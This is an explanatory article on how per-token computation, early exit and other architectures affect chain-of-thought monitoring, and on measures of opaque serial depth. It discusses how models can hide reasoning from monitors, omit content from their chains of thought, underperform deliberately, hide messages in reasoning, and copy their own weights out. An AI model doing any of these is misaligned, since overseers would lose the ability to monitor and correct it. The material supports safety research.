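# Variable-compute architectures and hidden reasoning in language models

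## Why computing steps per token matter for reading a model's reasoning

In a variable-compute architecture, a language model can use more or less computation on each piece of text, or on each answer, without any change in the text that people read. A standard language model does a fixed number of steps for every token (fragment of text) it writes, whether the token is a comma or the answer to a hard question. When a problem takes more steps than the model can do in one go, it has to write down some of its working, which people, or software acting for them, can then read. AI safety researchers value this side effect of the fixed step count, and variable-compute architectures may weaken it.

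### One question, followed through the network

Suppose someone types, "A shop buys 6 crates of 17 bottles, sends back 30 bottles and divides the rest equally among 8 shelves. How many bottles go on each shelf?" The answer takes three operations: 6 × 17 = 102, 102 − 30 = 72, and 72 ÷ 8 = 9. Each operation after the first uses the result of the previous one. This is serial computation, which extra processors can't shorten.

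The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In a typical layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector at each position, so that the vector at "crates" can include information about the 6 before it. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and picks one. A single run from input to next-token prediction is called a forward pass.

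The chosen token is added to the end of the text and the model runs again. It does not have to recompute the earlier tokens, because each token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding a new token cannot change them. Instead, the model stores a key and a value for each token at each layer, in what is called the KV cache. The key is used to measure how well a later token matches the stored one, and the value is the information passed to the later token when the match is good.

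The model's computation can be pictured as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Suppose a model has 40 layers and works out 102 at layer 10 of the question's last token. Layer 11 of that token can use the 102 to start on the subtraction, and layer 11 of any later token can read it through the KV cache. Layer 5 of a later token can't, because attention at layer 5 reads only keys and values computed from the output of layer 4, where the 102 did not exist yet. Real networks do not do arithmetic in such tidy stages, but information moves through them along the same routes.

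The vector h(t, l) at token t after layer l depends only on h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1) and so on up to h(t, l−1). Every step along a route therefore raises l by one, including steps from one token to a later one. In a 40-layer model, no hidden route is longer than 40 layers, even if the text runs to a million tokens. The KV cache carries a great deal of unreadable information from token to token, which lets the model do more work in parallel, but it never sends a late layer's result back to an early layer.

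The model can only return an intermediate result to the first layer by writing it out. If it writes "102", those characters enter at the bottom of the grid as new input, and all 40 layers are available for the subtraction. If it then writes "72", all 40 are available for the division. Text written on the way to an answer is called the chain of thought. *What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025) describes it as a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself.

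Each token of a model's written reasoning can hold only a little information. An example model in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a single token can carry about 17 bits, while the vector behind it holds 2,048 numbers. The paper defines opaque serial depth as the longest stretch of computation with no readable step in it.

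A current model could probably do the bottle puzzle in one pass. A version with several hundred dependent operations is another matter.

### The argument that long reasoning must surface

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses this grid to argue for safety monitoring. The paper has some forty authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), among others.

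Korbak and colleagues start from the harms that worry them most, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, or a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control without anyone noticing. These probably require planning, and planning requires working memory to store intermediate results and build on them. In a transformer, any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point, so the chain of thought has to serve as that memory for hard tasks. Models also tend to use words in their reasoning with the meanings people give them, because they learn from human text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must put some of its reasoning into text on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this reasoning by default.

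These premises are not equally solid. The claim about routes follows from the model's architecture and has some support from complexity theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if widely believed conjectures hold, a computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that no shallow circuit can solve. One of these is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions under uncertainty. Such results describe what happens as problems grow, so they can't be used to work out how large a plan fits into 40 layers.

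The premise about language describes how current models behave, and further training could make it less accurate. As for the premise about harm, Korbak and colleagues themselves leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

A monitor today is typically another AI model that reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text (chain of thought) behind them, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer properties of a model's behaviour from whatever it has access to. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors restricted to actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors with the chain of thought, and that longer chains were easier to monitor.

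### Necessity and habit

Models also write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Asked about the bottles, most will set out the three operations whether or not they need to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud and distinguish it from the necessity to do so. A monitor benefits from both, but a model can lose the propensity if its training changes or if it detects that someone is reading, while the necessity remains as long as its architecture and skill stay the same. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues could not say how much of the monitoring success up to then came from necessity and how much from propensity.

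Architecture mainly affects necessity, because it fixes how many computing steps fit between one written token and the next. An engineer can calculate that number from the model's design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) lists being able to determine depth measures before training as one of their advantages. Habit can be observed only in a trained model.

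OpenAI's own measurements fit this division fairly well. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports on two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, which some architectural changes improved. The second is how far a model can control what its chain of thought shows, which reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text produced by other models could increase. Such control is closer to the ability to break a habit than to the habit itself.

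Models are getting better at controlling their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's research post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that they had difficulty doing so. By December, UK AISI had tested newer models by telling them to leave particular content out of their reasoning. The newer models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results.

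Models can also come to need written reasoning less without a change in architecture, by learning to use the same number of layers better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which predict text more accurately after pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, can do more without written reasoning. Pachocki reports the same link. The recent change is large. 凤凰网科技 gives UK AISI's estimate that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best figure for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Any claim that a new architecture has made a model's reasoning less visible therefore has to separate the effect of the design from the effect of better pretraining, which a single before-and-after comparison cannot do.

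### Where the argument runs out

Some harmful reasoning is short and could fit in a single forward pass. A model may not need a plan to answer a test question wrongly on purpose or approve a payment it should have refused. Korbak and colleagues accept this and expect the problem to grow as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. They add that a chain of thought can look harmless because the harmful part happened in the activations, the internal vectors that don't appear in the transcript. A clean transcript is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model didn't need to write out its reasoning to do the task.

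Written reasoning may also misdescribe what produced the answer, which researchers call unfaithfulness. People disagree about how much this matters. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published in November 2025, Korbak argued that people overstate the problem because they test models on tasks that don't require a chain of thought, where the written reasoning can be just for show. Models have had difficulty misleading monitors on tasks that do require one.

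*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for monitoring failures in cases where the model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer. In the clearest experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to assign patients to one of ten thyroid conditions from 22 attributes. The researchers kept only cases in which the model, when forced to answer immediately, gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 1%. The chain of thought in these cases therefore cannot be a justification made up for an answer the model already had.

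They then deleted one attribute from the prompt and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right. If p₁ is the success rate with the attribute and p₀ the rate without it, at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct answers given with the attribute depended on it. For example, rates of 50% and 40% would give a share of at least a fifth. In the experiment, the share averaged at least 19% for the patient's sex and at least 24% for a field labelled "query on thyroxine". The model almost never gave either attribute as a reason in its chain of thought.

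Bürger and colleagues tested whether the patient's sex or the thyroxine field affected the diagnosis only in the final pass, after the model had done its long working in text. They took chains the model had written without the attribute, froze them where it had settled on an answer, put the attribute back into the prompt and recomputed only the answer. This recovered about 7% of the total effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence evidently came from changing the written reasoning, although that influence never appeared in the text.

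The experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so they do not show that a large model could hide a plot this way. A slight bias spread over many passes also differs from a plan. But the results do undermine the simple rule that a necessary chain of thought is a monitorable one. Bürger and colleagues propose asking instead how many consecutive forward passes the model needs to use mainly for the thing the monitor is looking for. They hypothesize, but have not tested, that monitoring becomes reliable once that number is high enough. If they are right, architecture matters here too, because a design that does more work in each pass needs fewer passes for a given line of thought.

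### Four ways to vary the computing

Korbak and colleagues listed new architectures among the developments that could end this kind of monitoring. In the talk, Korbak said a move away from transformers was probably the most worrying of them. But new architectures can affect the grid in quite different ways.

Early exit lets the model stop partway through its layers when its prediction for a token looks certain enough. In mixture-of-depths, a small learned router selects which tokens a layer processes, and the rest skip it. Pause tokens are extra tokens with no content that the model processes before it answers. Recurrent depth, also known as the looped transformer, runs the same block of layers several times before the model emits a token.

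To assess a design, we need to know how it changes maximum depth, average depth and the material a monitor can see. Maximum depth is the most serial steps the architecture allows between readable tokens, and average depth is the number it typically uses. The average can fall while the maximum rises, as might happen if a model uses fewer steps on commas and more on hard tokens. Average depth matters to a developer because it affects hardware costs. The argument from necessity depends on maximum depth, because one long hidden calculation at the wrong moment is enough to defeat a monitor, and the text around it may look the same as before.

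## The fixed-depth transformer: measuring what fits between two tokens

To compare designs by maximum depth, we need a unit of depth. Layers are the obvious choice for an ordinary transformer, but "layer" is an informal term. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalization step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, counts as a separate layer, and whether an attention layer should count for more than a plain matrix multiplication. Convention can settle such questions when all models have similar structures, but a new design may have no parts that correspond to the old layers. Two groups, one at Google DeepMind and one at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have therefore used ideas from complexity theory to define depth in much smaller steps.

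### Opaque serial depth

The Google DeepMind definition starts from circuits. A circuit is a diagram that breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates. Each gate computes one number from the circuit's inputs, the outputs of earlier gates, or both, so the circuit has no loops. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Placing gates side by side doesn't increase the depth, because they can all run at once.

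The count is meaningful only if each gate is simple, since otherwise one gate could compute the whole network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues permit two kinds of gate. One applies an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum, to two numbers. The other applies a function made of smooth (analytic) pieces to a single number. One such function is ReLU, which is common in neural networks and changes negative numbers to zero while leaving other numbers unchanged.

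Different circuits can calculate the same thing. To add four numbers, a circuit can add them one after another, which takes three steps, or add two pairs at once and then add the results, which takes two. For n numbers the second method takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function f:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

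Taking the minimum makes depth a property of what the network computes, regardless of how a programmer wrote it. But a huge lookup table that stores an answer for every possible input could then count as a shallow version of a very deep network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by considering only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's parameter count. Nobody can search all the remaining circuits, but any one that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the depth. The published figures for real models are all upper bounds of this kind.

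A model writing a long answer runs its network thousands of times, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole answer as one big circuit in which the output of each forward pass feeds the next. They mark some nodes (points in the circuit) as readable, including the prompt and the answer. From each readable node they trace the wires backwards, stop at any other readable node, and measure the depth of the circuit in between. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth they find. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass over the longest text the model accepts, however much reasoning the model writes out.

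Someone still has to judge which nodes are readable without a formal test. One approach is to check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what the node contains. Another is to consider what the node was trained to do. If it was trained to imitate human text, its words probably have their ordinary meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the tokens of current reasoning models are still readable, but they warn that much more reinforcement learning could change this, because it rewards the text for being useful to the model.

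### From nine steps to eleven thousand

For example, a small network might take one number as input, pass it through two hidden layers of four units each, and output one number. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), so this layer takes 4 steps. The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but has no ReLU, so it takes 3. The network's depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

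If each hidden layer had 1,024 units instead of four, each sum would take 10 steps instead of 2, and the total would be 25 steps. Making the layers 256 times as wide would therefore make the network less than three times as deep.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind. They worked out one set of bounds by hand and another with a program that reads the model's code.

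| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program | By-hand steps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 | 188 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and nearly all of the increase in depth comes from additional layers. Longer texts add little depth. For the 1B model the by-hand formula is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so going from 512 tokens to about 32,000 adds 48 steps.

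The depth of 4,490 counts small computational steps, not steps of reasoning. In a typical layer of the 1B model, the longest path has 169 steps, 124 of which add up long lists of numbers. Nearly half of the 169 are in normalization, where nobody expects much reasoning to happen. The bottle puzzle needed three dependent operations, but no one knows how many of these small steps a model uses for each operation.

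The program gives bounds about 28% higher than the hand calculation because it follows the code as written and misses shortcuts. For example, if the code multiplies six pairs of numbers, sums the products and then adds a constant, the program counts five steps, although a circuit can include the constant in the sum and finish in four. But the program takes seconds, while a careful hand calculation can take hours. It also needs only the architecture, so an engineer can run it on an untrained model.

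### NLS depth and its rules for readable text

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research keep this framework but replace much of the judgement about readability with rules. They call a node "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that node. This includes code, data files and images as well as prose.
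- The node's possible outputs must stay within that material, apart from a few markers with fixed meanings, such as the end of a text.
- The developer must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

A developer breaks the condition about outputs by adding new, meaningless tokens to the vocabulary and letting the model learn to reason in them, or by feeding the model's final vector straight back into its first layer. The condition about other kinds of data mainly closes a loophole. Suppose a developer trains one network to turn a model's activations into long passages of English and another to turn the passages back into activations, then places the pair between reasoning steps. The intermediate text might look sensible, but it would only serve to carry the activations from one step to the next.

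Sheffield and colleagues add that training must not send gradients from later steps back through the tokens. Gradients are the signals used to adjust a network's weights. If they passed through the tokens, small adjustments could give the tokens meanings that no reader would recognize. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not send gradients back through the tokens, because each gradient starts at the token the model chose.

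NLS depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no natural-language-rooted node, in the best circuit anyone can find. A developer can calculate it before training because the rules refer only to the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. Direct tests of what a model can do without written reasoning require a trained model, and their results depend on which tasks the testers choose and how hard they try to elicit its best performance.

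The measure applies to whole AI systems as well as single forward passes. An agent that writes its work summaries, notes and messages to other agents in text has the same NLS depth as a single forward pass. If it instead stored activations and read them back later, every step in that chain would count toward its depth.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is a partial loophole in the rules. It does not raise the trained model's NLS depth, even if the other model can do a great deal of hidden reasoning. But a shallow model might learn something from such a teacher that it could not have learned alone, such as how to hide messages in its written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose when they distil from high-depth models.

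### A formula and a model to try it on

The two groups also count steps differently. Redwood lets a gate apply any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. These rules lower the step count in several ways. Two of Gemma's 16-bit activations fit into a single value, successive operations on the same pair of numbers merge into one gate, and much of the normalization can run in parallel with other work.

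With these savings, Sheffield and colleagues lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. In 22 of its 26 layers, attention reaches back at most 512 tokens, and each layer takes 73 steps. In the other four, attention covers the whole text, and each layer takes 79 steps. Choosing the next token takes another 32. The total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

The two figures differ even though the model is the same, so depths from the two papers are not directly comparable. Ratios between models are safer, provided one group counted both models the same way. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers who want to keep an architecture secret give its depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

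For a standard transformer, they give an approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers are in each token's vector), and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms come from long sums, as they did in the small network. Each layer contains three sums over the width of the vector. Attention uses one to prepare its inputs and another to combine its results, and the small network that follows attention begins with the third. That network is usually four times as wide inside, so its closing sum takes ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 2 steps. Attention also compares tokens by summing over about 128 numbers, which takes 7 steps, and combines information from up to S tokens. The other operations take 8 steps, and 2 + 7 + 8 gives the 17.

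A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and room for 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps per layer. Its total NLS depth is therefore about 60 × 86 = 5,160. The same formula gives about 5,330 for Gemma 3 27B, less than half of its by-hand figure in the table.

Doubling the 60-layer model's text length to 262,144 tokens adds one step per layer, for a total of 5,220 steps. Doubling the width instead gives 5,400, and doubling the number of layers gives 10,320. A developer who wants much more hidden depth from a standard transformer has to add layers.

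### How fast depth has grown

Sheffield and colleagues found no significant growth in the depth of open models over recent years. Among open models with a written chain of thought, they found none above 17,000. They do not know the figures for closed models but would be surprised if any were more than twice that.

Developers make models bigger mostly by adding width or experts (small networks, only a few of which process each token). Across open models, NLS depth has risen roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses on each token. At that rate, doubling NLS depth takes about sixteen times as many active parameters.

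According to a widely used scaling rule, the best number of active parameters grows as the square root of training compute, so depth should grow as the eighth root. Training compute for leading models has risen about fivefold a year. If both patterns hold, depth will rise by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year, and double every three to four years. Developers could favour depth more than they have so far, but the exponent would have to rise a fair amount before depth grew quickly.

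Two open models have unusually high depth for their number of layers. In Moonshot's Kimi-K3, some layers keep a running summary of the text and update it at every token. Computed one by one, these updates would form a hidden path that grows with the length of the text, but an equivalent calculation needs far fewer serial steps. Because depth is defined by the shallowest circuit, Kimi-K3's depth is only moderately higher than an ordinary transformer's. Sheffield and colleagues find this extra depth somewhat concerning for monitoring, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

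The measure fails more clearly on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another Chinese company. Each of the model's 61 layers twice performs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers until its rows and columns balance. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200, more than twice the depth of the 60-layer model. But a run takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't be where the model forms a plan.

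Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and consider some repairs. A gate that accepted two 256-bit values could do the whole procedure on all 16 numbers in one step. But other parts of the definition would need to change, and a larger table would bring the problem back. Weighting each path by the amount of computing along it might work better. For now, a developer can ask for an exemption by showing how little computing a long chain involves and how few learned parameters it uses. That is reasonable for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the case is easy, but somebody will have to judge harder cases.

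### Are mixture-of-experts models shallower?

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can hold many more parameters than it uses on any one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that such models likely have less depth than dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. They base this on one comparison, in which their program gave a depth of 4,096 for a plain mixture-of-experts design with 11.4 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B.

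The designs differ in depth as well as in their experts, with 48 layers in Gemma 3 12B and 28 in the mixture-of-experts model. The program also evaluated Gemma at its maximum length of about 128,000 tokens and the other model at only 512.

The difference in length matters very little. Gemma's by-hand formula is 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T, so cutting the text to 512 tokens saves about 128 steps. It would also shorten some sums in the 40 layers where attention looks back over a limited window, saving perhaps 80 more. Together, these savings are a little over 2% of Gemma's by-hand depth.

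The number of layers matters much more. The program's figures work out to 235 steps per layer for Gemma and 146 for the mixture-of-experts model. If Gemma had 28 layers, its depth would be roughly 6,570. The layer count therefore accounts for about 4,700 steps, or nearly two-thirds, of the 7,172-step difference between the two models.

Normalization could explain most of the rest. Gemma 3 normalizes its vectors after attention and after the small network as well as before them, and again inside attention. By the hand count, these extra normalizations add 50 steps per layer in the 12B model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their other design as "vanilla", which suggests that it lacks them. Over 28 layers, and allowing for the program's higher counts, that comes to around 1,800 of the remaining 2,500 steps. The narrower vectors and shorter text would account for about 400 more.

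So the experts account for almost none of the difference in depth. If anything, they should make each layer slightly deeper, because the router has to score them before they can start and the model has to add up their results afterwards. The comparison supports the narrower claim that a developer who puts parameters into experts instead of layers gets a shallower model for about the same computation per token, but adding experts while keeping all 48 layers should not make the model shallower.

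### What models can do without writing

An engineer can calculate a model's depth without running it. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead tested how hard a task models can manage when they have to answer without a chain of thought, using more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. Their measure, the no-CoT time horizon, is how long humans take to do tasks that a model solves half the time under this restriction. The horizon has been doubling roughly every year and was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. 凤凰网科技 reports 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, but that figure comes from mathematics problems alone, so the two are not directly comparable.

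Horizons like these depend on how testers elicit answers from the model. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may not use its full ability when it has to answer immediately, in which case the test underestimates that ability. A model might also underperform deliberately. Testers can train the model on similar questions to bring out its best performance, but the training may also teach it new skills.

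Gould and colleagues also report that the horizon doubles with every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. At face value, going from 60 layers to 78 would double the horizon, and going from 60 to 120 would multiply it by about six. If adding layers caused the improvement, this relationship would be very useful for estimating how much hidden reasoning extra depth allows.

A correlation across existing models cannot establish that, because deeper models differ from shallower ones in many other ways. Under the fourth-root pattern, a model with 1.3 times the depth of another typically has about 2.7 times the active parameters. If its developer followed the usual scaling rule, it also had seven or eight times the training compute. Deeper models are often newer too, and may have learned from better data. All of this helps a model predict text, and Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI link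 better text prediction to better reasoning without a chain of thought. A long horizon could therefore come from the additional training as easily as from the additional layers.

The trend over time also suggests that layers are not the main cause. If layers alone drove a yearly doubling, models would need 1.3 times as many each year. Depth is projected to grow only 1.22 times per year, and in open models it has barely grown. Closed models may have deepened more, but their developers do not publish layer counts.

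The number of layers may still have an effect. Extra serial steps should help on problems that need them, and Wang and colleagues saw gains from some architectural changes. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train models on the same data with the same compute and vary only the number of layers.

### What depth leaves out

A model's written reasoning can become unreadable without any change in its NLS depth. Its tokens still count as natural-language-rooted even if the text drifts into garbled shorthand during reinforcement learning. Sheffield and colleagues chose to accept this because nobody can know before training how legible a model's reasoning will be. They considered requiring the text to look like ordinary language but leaned slightly against it, since the rule would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look clean. That training could make the reasoning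 less honest, or at least make dishonesty harder to spot.

Researchers could instead reword a trained model's reasoning and check whether the model still performs as well. If it does, it is probably relying on what the words mean to people. A drop in performance may mean the text carried information beyond that meaning, but rewording can also disrupt a model for harmless reasons. Sheffield and colleagues cite work in which rewording hurt performance by removing hedging words. They encourage developers to run such tests but leave them out of the definition because they require a finished model.

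Developers can also shorten the written reasoning directly by training a model to do several of its written steps inside one forward pass. This leaves the monitor with less to read, without changing the layers, the vocabulary or the NLS depth. The depth bound limits how many steps can fit in one pass, but a model that started well below the bound could lose a lot of its visible reasoning before reaching it.

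Current models seem to have such room. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examines whether models use their later layers to build on earlier results and do things a shallow model can't, or just to spread the same kind of work over more layers. In models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families, layers in the second half changed the vectors much less than those in the first half, with a fairly abrupt drop around the middle. Skipping layers in the second half also did much less damage than skipping layers in the first.

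Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured what share of its layers a model meaningfully uses. In the Qwen 2.5 family, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models used more layers, but the share stayed about the same. Training a model to write long chains of thought did not increase that share either. Hu and colleagues infer that such models reason better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply at each token.

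These findings are reassuring about how models behaved in 2025, but less so about future models. The argument that long reasoning has to surface relies on the upper bound, so unused layers don't affect it, but they do leave room for hidden reasoning to grow without changing NLS depth. Hu and colleagues also found that models did not use more layers on harder problems. They suggest that researchers could get models to use a larger share of their layers productively, or save compute by removing layers or stopping before the last one.

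## Early exit: stopping before the last layer

In a 60-layer model, the prediction for an easy token may stop changing well before the last layer. Early exit saves the remaining computation by emitting the token from an intermediate layer. Elbayad and colleagues introduced the method for text generation in 2020, according to *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025), and researchers have pursued it mainly for speed.

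### How the model decides to stop

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) describes CALM, an influential early version of this method. After each layer, the model computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the model outputs the token that this layer predicts. Otherwise it runs the next layer, so a token whose score never reaches the threshold goes through every layer.

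"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" compares three scores for deciding whether to stop at a layer. The first turns the layer's vector into probabilities for the whole vocabulary and takes the gap between the two most likely tokens. The second measures how similar the vector is to the previous layer's, since a vector that has stopped changing may need no more processing. The third comes from a small classifier trained to estimate whether this layer's top token matches the final layer's. The model skipped the most layers when it used the probability gap, but that score takes a lot of arithmetic because the vocabulary is so large.

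Schuster and colleagues set the threshold by trying lower and lower values on sample prompts. They used the lowest one that kept the expected difference from the full model's output below a chosen tolerance, with 95% confidence. Early exit made an 8-layer model up to about three times as fast on translation, summarization and question answering.

Early exit can save less computation in ordinary models. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, examined one coding prompt in Llama 1 7B and found that a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only 26% of the computation. They therefore changed the training to skip layers at random, later ones more often, and to train intermediate layers to predict the next token through the model's single output head.

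LayerSkip then uses the first few layers to draft several tokens quickly, and the remaining layers check them all in one pass. The model keeps the draft up to the first disagreement and replaces the first rejected token with the full model's choice. This generated text 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast as ordinary generation, because checking several tokens together takes less time than producing them one by one. Every token in the final text has still passed through all the layers, so drafting saves time without reducing depth.

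### The average falls and the maximum stays

The 60-layer example model takes 86 steps per layer. A token that exits at layer 24 uses a depth of about 24 × 86 = 2,064, plus a few steps for the exit itself, while a token that runs through all 60 layers uses 5,160. If 60% of tokens exit at layer 24 and the rest run through every layer, the average is about 3,300. The maximum is still 5,160, however few tokens reach the last layer. The exit test adds almost nothing to this maximum, since a circuit can run the later layers alongside the test and pick the result afterwards.

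When a model exits early based on confidence, uncertain tokens still go through every layer, and those are the tokens where one would expect difficult hidden reasoning. A low average number of layers per token is therefore weak evidence that the model does little of this reasoning.

To lower the maximum, a developer has to make every token exit early. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tried this on a 24-layer model with a readout at layer 12, a small trained matrix that converts an intermediate vector into the form the output head expects. The text typically became incoherent after about eight tokens, because each bad token became part of the context for the next one and the errors compounded. Retraining the readout on the model's own broken output improved its predictions a good deal but extended the coherent text to only nine tokens.

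Models trained for early exit perform better when stopped early, at least on narrow tasks. Elhoushi and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer model to turn requests into structured commands. When stopped at layer 12, it got 77% exactly right, while a model without early-exit training got none. But on open-ended factual questions, their version of Llama 2 7B scored 23% at its last layer and only 4% at its middle layer. For general use, a developer who wants a low maximum depth would probably do better to train a shallower model from the start.

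A gentler option is to reward the model for exiting early, as Viswanathan and collaborators propose in *Architectures for increased externalisation of reasoning*, a project with the AI safety group Geodesic Research. They argue that a model trained this way will do just enough hidden work to predict each token and move longer reasoning into its chain of thought. This could strengthen the habit of writing out reasoning but wouldn't make writing necessary, because the model can still use every layer when the benefit outweighs the lost reward.

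### Filling the gaps in the KV cache

A token that exits at layer 24 has no keys and values for layers 25 to 60. A later token that goes deeper needs something to read there. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, and *FlexEE* (2026) between them describe six ways round the problem:

| Repair | What a later token finds at layer 40 |
|---|---|
| State copying (CALM) | Keys and values that layer 40 computes from the earlier token's layer-24 vector |
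| Cache copying | Layer 24's own keys and values |
| Masking | Nothing, as the earlier token is invisible at this layer |
| Recomputation | The true entries, after the model resumes the earlier token from layer 24 |
| Decreasing exits | No entry is needed, because later tokens must exit at layer 24 or before |
| River-LLM | Entries from compressed copies of the skipped layers |

The choice of what to copy affects quality. Schuster and colleagues scored summaries by their overlap with reference summaries. Copying the state barely changed the score, from 38.32 to 38.24, but copying already computed keys and values lowered it to 23.02.

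None of the six methods lets deep information reach lower layers. Copying a layer-24 result up to layer 40 shortens the hidden path, and recomputation only restores the ordinary one, so the maximum path length doesn't change. River-LLM doesn't reduce the average length either, because its exited tokens still go through 4-bit copies of all the remaining layers. These copies run faster because their weights are stored less precisely, and Shen and Zou report a speedup of 1.53 to 2.16 times.

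*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a shared cache for looped models in which each loop overwrites the previous loop's state, so a later token can read an earlier token's deepest state during its own first loop. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) uses a cache that prevents this by giving each token only states from its current loop or earlier ones.

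### What newer models can save

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several models with an ideal exit rule that could compare each layer's output with the last layer's before deciding where to stop. They measured the largest share of layers each model could skip while losing at most 5% accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, Llama 3 8B only 0.18%, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B 7.3%. Larger models generally suited early exit better, while mixture-of-experts designs and further training made it harder.

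These figures probably understate what a purpose-built system could do, because Wei and colleagues applied the output head directly to the intermediate layers. Kaplan tested this method at mid-depth in a small Qwen model, counting a token as acceptable if it was among the full model's most likely choices, which together held 90% of the probability. At most about 1% of tokens were acceptable, compared with 61 to 78% for a trained readout.

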